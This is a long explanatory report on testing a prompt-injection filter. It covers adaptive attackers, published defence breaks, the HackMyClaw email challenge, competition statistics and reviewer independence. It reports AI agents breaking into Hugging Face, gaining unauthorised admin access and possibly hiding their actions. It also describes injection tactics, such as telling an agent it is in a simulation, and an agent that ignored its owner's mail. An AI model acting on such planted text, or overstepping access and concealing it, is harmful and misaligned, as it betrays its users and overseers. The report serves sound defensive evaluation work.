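> Two unpaid reviewers each spent about three hours in December 2026 reviewing a draft of this report and version 0.3 of the filter. One mainly read the report, and the other read parts of the code and tried some attacks on the test agent. They found ten flaws. I have corrected eight in version 0.4 and describe the other two under "Known problems". Nobody else has rerun the 1,000-text benchmark or read all the code, and nobody has reviewed version 0.4. The reviewers approved this description of their work but may not agree with my conclusions.

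The sentence about version 0.4 matters because the reviewers never saw the corrections, and a correction can introduce a new bug. It is easy to leave out because the corrections feel like part of the review. If a web page has room for only one line, she could write, "Two outside readers commented on an earlier version; nobody else has reproduced the results."

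## What happens to defences when the attacker adapts?

The tester spent some of his three hours attacking the filter. A real attacker might spend a week on it, and the developer still has no figure for what that attacker could achieve.

A static benchmark can't simulate an adaptive attacker, because it moves on to the next attack text when a filter blocks one. An adaptive attacker would use the block to work out what the filter had reacted to, then rewrite that part.

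### Running an adaptive evaluation

The developer could test her filter this way in six steps:

1. She states the defence: the filter's version and settings, the agent it protects, and the action the attacker wants, such as sending a private file to an outside address. None of this changes until the test is over.
2. She gives the attacker the design, including the code and rules, and lets him see the filter's verdict on each text.
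3. The attacker, who may be a person or a program, proposes some attacks.
4. She runs each attack on the complete agent and scores the result.
5. The attacker keeps the most promising attacks, revises them in the light of what happened, and goes back to step 3.
6. The test stops at a budget she chose beforehand, say 100 tries per task. She reports how many tasks the attacker broke and how many tries each one took.

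An attacking program needs more than a yes or no from step 4, because if its first 50 attacks all fail, it can't tell which of them to improve. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues therefore give partial credit in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). An attack scores 0.4 points if the agent calls the tool the attacker wanted, and up to 0.6 more for the right details. It counts as a success only if its score is above 0.99.

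An attack program can also learn to raise its score without achieving anything. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) saw one learn to repeat a phrase many times, because models tend to echo repeated text. The repetition scored well but revealed almost nothing about the defence, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### Earlier failures with image classifiers

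The same thing had already happened to defences for image classifiers. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke a series of published defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. In 2019 Carlini and others published advice on testing such defences, including stating a threat model and designing attacks for the particular defence. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke another group of defences, whose makers had tried adaptive attacks on them. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are now tested less well than image defences were a decade ago. Language-model defences are also harder to test well. Simple programs that needed little computation beat image defences more reliably than any person could, but in 2025 skilled people still often outdid the programs that attack language models.

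### Twelve defences, attacked again

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere reported attacks on 12 recent defences. Ten aim to stop prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, aim to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its own rules.

- Three defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off trusted text from outside text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to prevent harmful answers.
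- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, like the one in the example.
- Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and raises an alarm if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from the outside text.

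Most of the defences' makers had reported attack success rates near zero, including 2% for MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo's static attacks. Data Sentinel's makers reported that it missed almost no attacks.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attackers they thought most likely to beat it. One attacker used reinforcement learning. A language model wrote an attack, saw the response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. It did this in 32 separate sessions for each test case, and training then made the model more likely to write the kinds of attack that had scored well. This attacker succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case tried against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

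Nasr and colleagues used another automated attacker only on RPO. It calculated from the model's internals which changes of wording would help the attack most, and it succeeded 96% of the time.

The third automated attacker was a search program that kept a pool of past attacks. One language model rewrote the promising ones, and another graded the results from 1 to 10. The program had up to 800 tries at each of 80 AgentDojo cases. Against filters, it received the verdict and the confidence score. The table gives its results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The "fixed attack" is AgentDojo's standard template.

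| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded | Ordinary tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

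PIGuard resisted best, but with it the agent finished only about half as many ordinary tasks as with no defence. When the attacker's search succeeded, it typically took 46 tries against PIGuard and 13 against an unprotected agent, but the extra tries would hardly hinder an attacker who can send 46 emails.

On a different model, GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even with no defence. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time both with and without PromptGuard. A developer who tested PromptGuard on this model with only the fixed attack would have measured perfect protection, even though the filter did not reduce the success rate of either attack.

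Filters have trouble with these attacks because many successful texts don't look hostile. They present the attacker's task as a routine step the agent must complete before it can help the user, much as a real office notice might. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of genuine mail.

### People against the search program

More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, and they beat every challenge. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them that a defence might be in place.

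Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search program on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The program succeeded on 20 of them (69%) within 800 tries, while the people together succeeded on all 29. This comparison favours the people, because a combination counted as broken if anyone succeeded, and hundreds of people might attempt it, while the program had a single run. Three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

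The program did about as well as a strong individual, but a crowd succeeded in nine cases where the program had failed. A small team can't assemble a crowd, but it can use both a program and a person, and the two will probably miss different weaknesses.

Nasr and colleagues write that, in their experience, a defence whose only evidence is an almost perfect score on a public benchmark often turns out to be one of the easiest to beat. They advise developers to attack their own defences by hand, since developers know best where the weaknesses are, and to give other people the code and an easy way to test it. They also advise against making it the goal to beat any particular attack program, because a defence can resist one program and still fail against another. Nor should developers trust a language model's judgement of whether an attack succeeded, since an attacker can fool that model too.

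Nasr and colleagues tested the 12 defences on different benchmarks, so the attack success rates can't be used to rank them. The models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 Mini resisted noticeably better than the others, with the search attack succeeding between 47% and 81% of the time depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break it too, but they didn't test that. They also left out CaMeL and similar designs, which plan the agent's actions before it reads any outside text, because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen cases. The results therefore apply only to defences that depend on a model or classifier resisting or recognising an attack.

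*AutoDojo* (2026) supports the same conclusion with an adaptive benchmark that needs only a few tries, and reports results for ten defences. With GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, PIGuard blocked every static attack but let 28% of the adaptive ones succeed. That is well below the 71% in the table, though both the model and the attacker were different. Some defences gave real protection, especially those that restrict the whole system instead of looking for suspicious text.

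### Nine ways to keep a secret

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test with a narrower goal in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They gave a chatbot hidden instructions containing three secrets, including a login token, and had an attacking program try to extract the secrets by sending it messages. The program sent ten messages per round, kept the five best, and rewrote them for the next round while mixing in strategies it had seldom tried. In the main tests, the chatbot and the attacking program both used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The program sent more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations.

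Each leaked secret was worth 0.3 points, with small additions for other parts of the instructions. The chatbot with no added defence gave everything away almost at once. Deep and colleagues counted any other defence as broken when a reply scored 0.9 or more:

| Defence | Broken at round |
|---|---|
| Filter on incoming messages | 39 |
| Rules in the prompt against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
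| Priority levels for instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter alone | Never, in 500 rounds |
| All defences together | Never, in 500 rounds |
| All except the output filter | Not in 5,000 attacks |

The first defence to fail was the one most similar to the developer's filter. It combined fixed patterns with a language model that screened for injections, and it failed after fewer than 400 messages. A short test could have misled reviewers about the last defence to fail, because the worst leak had scored only 0.05 after 25 rounds but 0.95 by round 277.

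The output filter was ordinary application code that blocked any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues ran each of the two configurations that included it three times, with 5,000 attacks per run, and found no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, but six runs of that size would make 30,000. They conclude that security limits belong in code outside the model, because persuasion doesn't work on a string comparison.

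That conclusion is reasonable, but the count of zero leaks is weak evidence for it. The scoring program searched for exact strings, in nearly the same way as the filter. If the chatbot had spelled out a token letter by letter, the reply would have passed the filter and the scorer would have recorded no leak. The attacker had no reason to try this, since it would have earned no points. Deep and colleagues admit that both programs miss encoded and reworded secrets. A fair test would have decoded the replies, or checked whether an attacker could use them to log in.

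The last row of the table complicates the paper's claim that only output filtering stopped the attacks. With every defence except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.1, so no attack revealed a complete secret. Most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's services by name.

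### Why an agent's actions are harder to protect

Filtering secrets from a model's output is an unusually easy task. The developer knows the secrets in advance, there are only three of them, and none should ever appear in a reply. The filter doesn't have to infer what the user wanted or why the model wrote what it did.

Most harmful actions by an agent have no signature that a filter could match. Suppose an agent sends a quarterly report to an outside address. This is correct if the user requested it and a serious breach if the instruction came from a planted email, but the tool call may be identical in both cases. A list of forbidden strings therefore can't distinguish them. Doing so requires tracking where the instruction and the address came from, which CaMeL does with labels.

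An agent can also do damage that a filter checking only its replies would miss. It might delete a file, accept a meeting or change a setting, and then give the user a good summary of their mail.

If a developer's test agent holds a password, she can write a few lines of code to stop that exact password from appearing in any outgoing message. This check is worth having even though an attacker might get round it by encoding the password. However, she can't write similar code to block everything the user didn't want.

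### Adaptive results published in 2026

Model makers now test their own models with adaptive attackers. For its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used Gray Swan's Shade on the 40 coding scenarios described earlier. The safeguards in these tests were probes, which check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The Gemini 4 Argon figures come from the November research report by Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

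| Model | Attacker | Tries per scenario | Broken without safeguards | Broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | Shade | 200 | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, with thinking | Shade | 200 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, without thinking | Shade | 200 | 8 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with thinking | Shade | 200 | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Agent swarm | 150 | 13 of 100 | Not tested |
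| Gemini 4 Argon | Agent swarm | 320 | 34 of 100 | Not tested |

The tasks and attackers differ too much to compare Claude with Gemini. Shade had trained against earlier models before Anthropic used it to test Opus 5, so an attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might do better. The 2.0% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5 within 15 attempts doesn't belong in this table, because it comes from a fixed set of 1,130 attacks collected in a competition.

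Google DeepMind's attacker uses 16 AI agents that work in pairs, each with up to 20 tries. The agents post notes for one another and can look up the best attacks so far. Fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's public competition succeed against recent Gemini models, but DeepMind's attacker broke a third of the scenarios on the most robust model it faced and at least 90% on the other six. Three of those six were open models, and it broke 99 of 100 scenarios on each.

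The attacker in these tests wanted only to trigger a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a task about tutoring. Kurakin and colleagues chose this goal to measure whether a model obeys planted text, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model might well refuse a harmful instruction but follow a harmless one. They also switched off the defences Google runs outside the model. The 34% is therefore not an estimate of how often an attacker could rob a Gemini user.

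### Are these attackers unrealistically strong?

Anthropic acknowledges that its own tests favour the attacker and calls their threat model "deliberately permissive". The attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test and has many tries at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up the agent, and each failed attempt makes it more likely that someone will notice them.

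The objection is right that an adaptive success rate does not predict the share of real attacks that will work. A company that hosts its own agent can watch for repeated attacks and close the attacker's account, and an outside attacker would not normally see a filter's confidence score.

Leaving out tests against adaptive attackers is hard to justify, particularly for a filter that anyone can download. An attacker can install the filter, fail 800 times without anyone noticing, and send only the text that worked. Hiding the design would help less than the maker might hope. On one model, the search attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against the MELON defence 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with it.

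Attackers also improve. When Kurakin and colleagues used the weaker Gemini Flash models to attack Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries per scenario produced no successes. When Argon attacked itself, it broke 13% of scenarios with the same number of tries. Anyone who had tested only with the weaker attackers would have reported a perfect score and had to withdraw it when the stronger model came out. Attackers also did better when they could learn from one scenario to the next. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, an attacker that started with no strategies broke 65% of scenarios within 150 tries, and 95% when it could save and reuse what had worked.

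Changing the test can remove part of the objection. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a red team that uses software to develop attacks, then tests them on varied conversations the attacker knows nothing about. The developer could similarly let an attacker practise on some tasks, then try the most successful attack texts on others. Results on the practice tasks would show what an attacker can do with an exact copy of the target, and results on the new tasks would show what the same attacker can do against an unfamiliar one.

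### The least a maker should run

The 1% attack success rate that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5 is much stronger evidence than the developer's 1%, because Anthropic's attacker combined several known techniques and had 100 tries in each environment. The developer has to run her own test with an adaptive attacker, because she can't estimate that result from her existing figure. PIGuard and MELON both had a 0% attack success rate against the fixed attack, then failed most of the time once the attacker adapted.

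*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes a set-up that a small team could afford. LaunchSafe Research tested Progent, a mostly deterministic defence, on a single graphics processor. It ran the same tasks under three conditions: a standard attack with no defence, the standard attack with Progent, and an adaptive attack aimed at the one part of Progent that relies on a language model. The developer should add a fourth, the adaptive attack with no defence. Without it she can't tell how much her filter contributes, as the GPT-5 Mini results showed.

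Before publishing, she should do at least the following:

- Run the public list through a complete agent, with the filter on and off.
- Spend a day trying to beat the filter by hand with its rules in front of her.
- Run an automated adaptive attacker that has the filter's code and sees its verdicts, on at least 20 tasks with 100 tries each, again with the filter on and off.
- Try the best of those attacks on tasks the attacker hasn't seen.
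- Give one outside person who attacks agents regularly the same access.
- Read every successful attack to make sure that the agent really took the forbidden action.
- Measure false alarms and finished tasks at exactly the settings used in the attacks.

The automated part needs at most 4,000 agent runs for 20 tasks. At two cents a run, that would be $80, plus the cost of the attacking model.

Suppose the attacker hijacks the agent in 18 of the 20 tasks with the filter off and 11 with it on, and its best texts then work on 4 of 20 new tasks with the filter on. The filter seems to help, though 20 tasks are few, and the 95% interval for 11 out of 20 runs from about 32% to 77%. If she now adds rules against the attacks that worked, the attacker has to start again on the new version. If she publishes version 0.4 as it stands, she should put this directly after the benchmark result:

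An automated attacker that had read the filter's rules took over the test agent in 11 of 20 tasks, with up to 100 tries at each. Without the filter, it succeeded in 18. With the filter on, its best attacks also worked on 4 of 20 tasks it had not practised on.

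## What does it show when nobody breaks the tool?

Suppose the developer repairs her filter, connects it to a test mailbox and invites anyone on the internet to attack it. After a week nobody has got through, and she wants to announce that thousands of people tried and failed. That would be true, but readers couldn't judge how much it shows about the filter's security without knowing who those people were and how hard they tried.

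### Six thousand emails and no leak

Fernando Irarrázaval ran a public challenge like this in February 2026. He gave an AI agent named Fiu an email address, posted the address on the forum Hacker News, and dared readers to make Fiu reveal the contents of a secrets file. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, a program for running personal assistants. The challenge, HackMyClaw, began with a $100 prize. The prize rose to $1,000 when the firm Abnormal AI became a sponsor, according to a notice that hentrep quoted in *HackMyClaw*.

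In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), Irarrázaval describes the defence as a basic 15-line prompt. In it, he told Fiu never to reveal the secrets, and never to run commands, change its own files or send data to outside servers because of something in an email. Fiu was able to send emails, but he had told it to get his approval first.

Within three days, 4,000 emails had arrived from 1,600 senders. The senders posed as auditors, administrators and Fiu's own future self, and several tried French, Spanish or Italian. None of them got the secret. Irarrázaval writes that subtler messages, such as fake support tickets, came closer than crude commands, but he doesn't say how he judged closeness. In late June Willison put the total at 6,000 attempts, with no leak. By then the challenge had cost $500 in model fees, and the volume of email had led Google to suspend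 the account.

### The rule of three

A run of failures can put a limit on how often an attack works. If every try has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the tries are independent, then all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that would still give a clean run 5% of the time, solve

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the 95% upper limit on the success rate.

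| Tries, all failed | 95% upper limit per try | Chance of a break in 1,000 more tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Almost 100% |
| 720 | 0.42% | 98% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 39% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

The row for 720 matches Trajectory Labs' test of Claude Code's auto mode, in which no attempt succeeded. For HackMyClaw, the limit is 0.05%, or one success in 2,000 tries. The true rate could be zero, but if it is at the limit, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails has a 39% chance of getting the secret.

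### Why 6,000 emails were not 6,000 trials

Even the 0.05% is too favourable to Fiu, because the emails were neither independent nor equally likely to work.

Many of the 6,000 emails were variations on one another. One person sent 20 in four minutes, and thousands of strangers who all want the same file will often think of the same trick. If the emails amounted to only 300 different attacks, the upper limit on the success rate would be 3/300, or 1%.

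The participants' skill also varied, and an average over beginners is weak evidence of what an expert could do. Someone who succeeds once in 20 tries on average would have to fail about 60 times in a row before the failures became surprising. About 2,000 people took part, and they sent an average of three emails each. The best attackers may not have sent any, since anyone with a reliable attack on a leading model probably has better options than revealing it for $1,000.

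Participants also had little chance to adapt. Irarrázaval wanted Fiu to answer every email, but that cost too much, so most attacks were single attempts. He thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with Fiu would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once.

A commenter called jimrandomh raised a different problem in the Hacker News thread *HackMyClaw*. Fiu checked its mail once an hour, so it would process many attacks together, and the clumsy ones would make the subtle ones more obvious. At 4,000 emails in three days, an hourly batch would have averaged about 56. Later that day, another commenter noticed that Fiu was labelling almost all its mail as attacks, including the kind of message it had earlier treated as a friendly greeting.

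Irarrázaval's account supports the objection. Around the 500th email, Fiu wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. When someone congratulated it on the challenge's popularity, it replied that the compliment might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets. An ordinary user's agent would have no such warning, because it would receive one planted email among a day's normal mail.

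After a few hundred attacks, Fiu also began to skip emails that resembled earlier ones, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. He doesn't say how many emails it skipped. Skipping an email protects the secret, but an assistant that ignores its owner's mail isn't much use, and nobody measured how much real work Fiu could still do.

The attackers knew that the secret existed and what the file was called, which made the challenge easier in that respect than a real attack would be.

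### What the result does support

The result is good evidence that Fiu was not an easy target. Hundreds of different tricks, including many common ones, failed against Opus 4.6 with a short set of instructions. These failures make it seem less likely that a stranger could get the file with one cleverly worded email.

The result doesn't show which part of the system stopped the attacks. Irarrázaval concludes that "simple instructions work", but also says the choice of model is probably why nobody succeeded. He could have separated the two effects by sending the same emails to Opus 4.6 without the instructions and to a weaker model with them. He says he would like to test weaker models.

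The result also doesn't show that the same model would resist injection in other uses. In Anthropic's own tests, the model's resistance depended heavily on whether it was writing code or operating a graphical interface. Willison sees the challenge as a sign that the AI companies' training has made injection much harder, which seems right. But he also seems right to advise against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts offer "no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker.

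### Three success rates for one competition

Attackers have succeeded in larger competitions. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited the public to attack agents built on 22 models. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings, such as a medical office whose agent must not show one patient's records to another. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded over 62,000 times.

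That is a success rate of 3.4%, yet a table in the same paper gives an average of 12.7%. The paper also reports a rate of 100%, because participants broke every model on every target behaviour.

The 100% is the share of behaviours that somebody managed to produce at least once. The 12.7% is harder to explain. It can't be the share of all attempts that succeeded, which was 3.4%. The table splits the 12.7% into direct attacks, at 5.7%, and indirect ones, at 27.1%, and then by type of harm. Its lowest figure is 4.2%, and rates that high can't average 3.4%. The 12.7% can't be a plain average over the models either, because The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* gives the range for individual models as 1.5% to 6.7%.

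Zou and colleagues don't say how they averaged, but one likely explanation is that they gave each setting equal weight. Suppose attackers break an easy setting on 30 of 100 tries, then move on to a hard one and break it on 9 of 900. Their overall success rate is 3.9% (39 of 1,000 tries), but the average of the two settings' rates (30% and 1%) is 15.5%.

The other possibility is that the two figures have different denominators. In Gray Swan's later competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, participants could try an attack as often as they liked and submit it for judging only when it seemed to have worked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes, which is 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions for judging. These percentages are close to the earlier competition's 3.4% and 12.7%,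 though that may be a coincidence.

Some of the 62,000 successes in 2025 weren't real breaks. One agent had orders not to speak French. A participant had it repeat "week-end" 100 times, and the automated judge accepted it. Another participant had to make an agent sell insulin above the legal price. He told the agent that the insulin was ten times as concentrated, so it believed the higher price was fair. The judge accepted that too, although the rules required the agent to know it was doing wrong.

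### Why persistence matters

Dziemian and colleagues report attack success rates for the Arena's 13 models, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and met further conditions, which usually included giving the user no sign of the action in its final reply.

At Opus 4.5's rate, 6,000 independent tries would produce about 30 successes, whereas HackMyClaw had none against the next version of the model. Opus 4.6 may simply be harder to fool. But the Arena's participants could also read the whole conversation before attacking, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and saw the agent's response at once. They also tried far more often:

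| | HackMyClaw | 2025 agent competition | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 2,000 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 6,000 | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Attempts per person | 3 | 900 | 585 |
| Prize money | $1,000 | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per person | $0.50 | $86 | $86 |
| Successes | 0 | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |

The averages don't show how much participants differed. In the Arena, a single participant submitted the most widely successful group of attacks, 63 nearly identical messages telling the agent that it was inside a simulation with a special control panel. These attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that participant, several models would probably have looked safer than they were.

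Because the attackers could see so much, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to an attack with one chance to work. That seems too strong, since the rates average over beginners and experts, and an expert who could see as much could do better than the average. The researchers also ran each attack only once per model, and when they reran the successful ones, many failed. Presumably some of the failed attacks would have worked on a second run, and the same may be true of the emails that failed against Fiu.

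The Arena's results don't apply to filters like the developer's. The organisers asked companies to switch off any filters around their models.

### Designing an informative challenge

The developer can't afford $40,000 in prizes, but she can make a small challenge informative by checking whether her attackers are skilled. The Arena did this without special effort. Its participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro on 8.5% of attempts, so their low success rate against Opus 4.5 wasn't just due to a lack of skill. HackMyClaw had no such comparison, so nobody knows whether the same 2,000 people could have broken a weaker agent.

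The developer could get a comparison by planting known flaws in copies of the filter. Suppose 40 people attack three versions without knowing which is which: the real filter, a copy with an obvious hole and a copy with a subtle one. Nobody breaks the real filter, 26 people find the obvious hole, and one finds the subtle hole. She can say with some confidence that the real filter has no hole as easy to find as the obvious one.

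She can't say the same about subtle holes. If each person has a one in 40 chance of finding one, then all 40 will miss it with probability

(1 − 1/40)⁴⁰ ≈ 36%

That estimate is rough because it depends on a single discovery, and she can plant only the kinds of flaw she has thought of. She should also state in the rules that some copies have planted flaws, and pay for finding them, or participants will feel she has wasted their time.

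Each attack should go to a fresh copy of the agent, with no memory of earlier attacks, and arrive among ordinary emails. This would prevent most of the problems with Fiu's hourly batches. Each test would cost more because the agent would read more text, but she would learn more from 500 attacks tested this way than from 6,000 sent to an agent that already expects them. She should also show the attackers how the agent responded, so that they can adapt as a real attacker would.

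Prizes have to attract people who can break the tool and keep them trying. A single prize mostly draws a few tries each from many people. With $1,000, the developer might do better to pay two experienced attackers $100 an hour for five hours each, because they will keep going after their first ideas fail. Experienced attackers also have well-paid alternatives. For example, Gray Swan's *Latest News* announces a challenge with $300,000 in prizes in October 2026.

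Some of the prize money should reward people for showing that the tool is too strict. According to Gray Swan's *agent red teaming*, the organisers set aside $10,000 in 2025 for participants who found the most "over-refusals". The developer could offer $20 for each new kind of harmless email that her filter blocks, up to a limit, which a filter that blocked too much would soon reach.

To show how much effort went into the attacks, the developer should record how many people took part, how long they spent, how many attempts each made and how many attacks were really different. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their count but still counted an attack with one word changed as new. The developer could group near copies by hand and use the number of groups in the rule of three. The grouping depends on judgement, so she should publish it alongside the raw total.

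She should publish the design before the challenge begins. On HackMyClaw's first day, the site's FAQ said that Fiu would reply to participants' emails, but another line said it couldn't reply without human approval. One commenter in the *HackMyClaw* thread wrote that anyone could configure a bot so uncooperative that it never leaked anything, and wanted proof that Fiu could still do useful work. Irarrázaval's account links to Fiu's configuration and a log of the attacks, so others can examine much of what he did.

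For her own challenge, the developer should state the filter's rules, the agent's instructions, how it reads mail, what it remembers and exactly what counts as a break. She should also read every claimed success herself, partly because of what participants got past the judges in 2025.

Afterwards, she should publish the failures along with the result. The failed attacks let a reviewer see what nobody tried, such as splitting an instruction across two emails. Failures of the test itself matter too, including emails the agent never read and hours when the mailbox was down. Her announcement might read:

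In two weeks, 40 people made 2,400 attempts to get a private file past version 0.5 of the filter. The total excludes 35 emails that the agent never read. I count 300 different attacks among the attempts, and none succeeded. Of the same 40 people, 26 broke a copy of the filter with an obvious planted weakness, but only one broke a copy with a subtle one.

By the rule of three, 300 different attacks give an upper limit of 1%, and even that applies only to attackers like these 40.

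She also has to report any earlier challenge in which somebody broke the filter. Otherwise she could keep patching it and running new challenges until nobody broke it. Even if the patches did nothing and the filter had a 50% chance of surviving each challenge, she would have about a 97% chance of at least one clean result in five challenges.

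## When is a reviewer independent?

Forty strangers attacked the filter in the developer's challenge, but she wrote the rules, judged every claimed success and wrote the announcement. A maker can easily control a review's scope, say, without controlling its methods or conclusions, so it helps to split the question of independence into six narrower ones:

- Who chose the reviewer? A maker who approaches ten people can pick the three who sound friendliest.
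- Who pays, and who gains from a particular result?
- Who sets the scope? A reviewer who may test only English emails won't find out what happens in Spanish.
- Who controls access to the system, the records and the tools for studying them?
- Who can change the text before readers see it?
- Who decides whether the reviewer gets another job?

The tester who spent three hours attacking the filter does well on most of these. The developer chose him and wrote the description of his work that readers will see, though he approved it. But he is unpaid, needs no favours from her, and can try any attack he likes on his own copy. Because he has the code, he could keep testing even if they fell out. Someone testing a large company's unreleased model could lose access at any time.

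### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in three outside investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their 2026 paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes in detail the terms they worked under.

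On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, including what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and whether they had hidden their actions. Six resemble questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the other, which was whether the benchmark the agents were working on had contributed to their behaviour. That is a fair question, although the answer could shift some blame away from OpenAI's models. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were.

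OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to a shared software store on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. But OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

The end date made even the evidence from inside the period less certain. The investigators relied on a copy of the agents' messages that OpenAI made on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system holding those messages and could have edited or deleted some. Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely, but they couldn't check because they had no transcripts from the later break-in.

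OpenAI gave the investigators more access as their work went on. It first allowed a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and raised the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The extra visits allowed the investigators to correct at least one mistake. They had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in the agents' project, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

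They also tested whether the records were complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. The filter's reviewers could similarly pick 20 of the 1,000 benchmark texts and ask the developer for the log of each.

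About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to the model. Nobody outside OpenAI could therefore rerun the model with altered evidence, as Anthropic did when it studied Mythos 5.

METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Three people couldn't read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had Sol look again, it suggested that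 its summary might have been too harsh. The investigators noticed no outright lies from Sol, but they aren't confident that they would have.

A volunteer can depend on the maker's tools in the same way. The developer gave her tester a script that shows whether an attack worked. If the script has a bug, he will repeat her mistake, so he should sometimes check the fake mail server for the stolen file himself.

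OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report, except for a general account of the scope and terms. The investigators also changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. They admit considering that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

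### Should anyone call it independent?

Some critics said the investigators were not independent. OpenAI could redact the report, refuse access next time and stop supplying free computing, and it still got good publicity from an outside investigation. One critic wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that official air-crash investigators have. This critic thought the investigators had done a great job on the terms they were given, and blamed OpenAI for those terms.

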